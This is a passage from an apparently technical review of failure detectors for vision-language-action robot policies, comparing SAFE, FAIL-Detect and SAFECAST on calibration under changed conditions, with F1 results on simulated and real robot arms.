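Only the highest-scoring step of each run counts, so the early steps of a failed run can keep low scores. A second penalty treats the sharpest rise in score within each failed run as the likely start of the failure. It applies unless the average score from that step onward exceeds the average before it by another margin. For scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the failure would start at the third step, and the averages would be 0.15 before it and 0.85 from it onward.

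Using the detector's own scores to estimate where the failure starts risks circularity. Park and colleagues compared the estimated start with human annotations and found that the two were close, and that training with the annotated start gave similar results.

They tested the method with OpenVLA, π0 and the newer π0.5 on two simulated benchmarks and a real xArm 6. Its balanced accuracy was up to 11.7 points higher than that of the best earlier classifier, and its alarms came close to the annotated start of the failure. New tasks were again difficult for OOD detectors. With OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the best detector, a nearest-neighbour score, had a balanced accuracy of 0.758 on training tasks and 0.639 on new ones.

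### When the calibration no longer fits

A threshold set under old conditions can fail under new ones, even if the detector locates failures more precisely. On new tasks, SAFE's false-alarm rate exceeded the chosen $\alpha$ in three of five benchmarks. The problem was more severe for FAIL-Detect on real robots. Xu and colleagues calibrated it under normal conditions, then crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or swapped the usual white or grey cleaning towel for a green one. Most of the scores they tried did worse after these changes, and some flagged nearly every successful run as a failure.

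Calibrating on successful runs from the changed setting helped, but this requires knowing the new setting and collecting runs there first. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these alarms were reasonable, because the successful runs were often slow and jerky.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) prepare a SAFE detector for such changes by creating some of them. They add distracting objects to a scene or reword the instruction, run the VLA again, and include the new runs in the detector's training and calibration data. They test it on different and often larger changes, including new objects, clutter, altered lighting and different starting positions.

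Their main measure is F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right. These are averages over nine values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9:

| Detector | π0, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every run | 0.527 | 0.831 | 0.732 | 0.765 |
| SAFE | 0.713 | 0.859 | 0.409 | 0.748 |
| SAFECAST | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.541 | 0.805 |

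SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every column, but with π0 on the real arm both had a lower F1 than flagging every run. Flagging every run is useless in practice and gets a high F1 when most runs fail, but the two methods' low values still indicate a serious problem. At $\alpha = 0.1$, which is more realistic than most of the nine settings, SAFE's F1 was 0.169 and SAFECAST's was 0.303. These values imply that SAFE caught only about a tenth of the failures and SAFECAST about a fifth. The main problem here was missed failures, whereas FAIL-Detect's outdated thresholds had caused false alarms. A conformal band doesn't limit missed failures, even when the calibration fits.

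Rajaprakash and colleagues also report areas under the ROC curve, but these cover only the part of the curve that their values of $\alpha$ reached. Flagging every run scores 0 on this measure instead of 0.5, so these areas aren't comparable with SAFE's published AUROCs.

Training detectors on simulated runs may reduce the need to collect real ones. For π0 on the real arm, a detector trained in simulation and calibrated on altered real runs had an average F1 of 0.523, compared with 0.478 for one trained and calibrated only on the smaller set of real runs.

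SAFECAST doesn't restore the conformal guarantee, because the altered runs only approximate the conditions the robot will meet later. Adding more kinds of changes didn't reliably improve the approximation. Detection was generally worse when Rajaprakash and colleagues also varied lighting, table texture and other features in the simulated training and calibration runs than when they only added distracting objects and reworded the instructions.
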